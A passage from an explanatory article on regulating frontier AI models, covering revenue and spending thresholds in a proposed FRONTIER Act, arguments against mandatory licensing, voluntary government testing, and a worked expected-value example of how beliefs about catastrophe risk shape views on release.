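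Spending thresholds can also miss dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would require verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise these amounts but not lower them. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would not need a verifier until it passed both thresholds.

Others oppose any compulsory vetting. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and critics of stricter controls warn that slowing American developers would help their foreign competitors, as The Standard reports. There is also a good argument that if nobody can reliably measure a model's dangers, a regulator's refusals will be partly guesswork.

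People who take this view could still support a public body that funds research, offers voluntary tests and warns companies about vulnerabilities. These would be almost the only ways left for the government to prevent harm before release. The field studies suggest that such help works less well without enforcement, although developers have often fixed problems that government testers found.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. With the same benefit of 10 and possible harm of 1,000 as before, someone who thinks one model in 1,000 is dangerous will want to release them all, for an average gain of about 9 per model. The imperfect test from the earlier examples would add only 0.3 to this, so paying 3 per model for it would seem like a waste. Someone who thinks one model in ten is dangerous will refuse every model until a much better test exists. Both reason correctly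 from their own estimates, and better tests are one of the few ways to find out whose estimate is closer.
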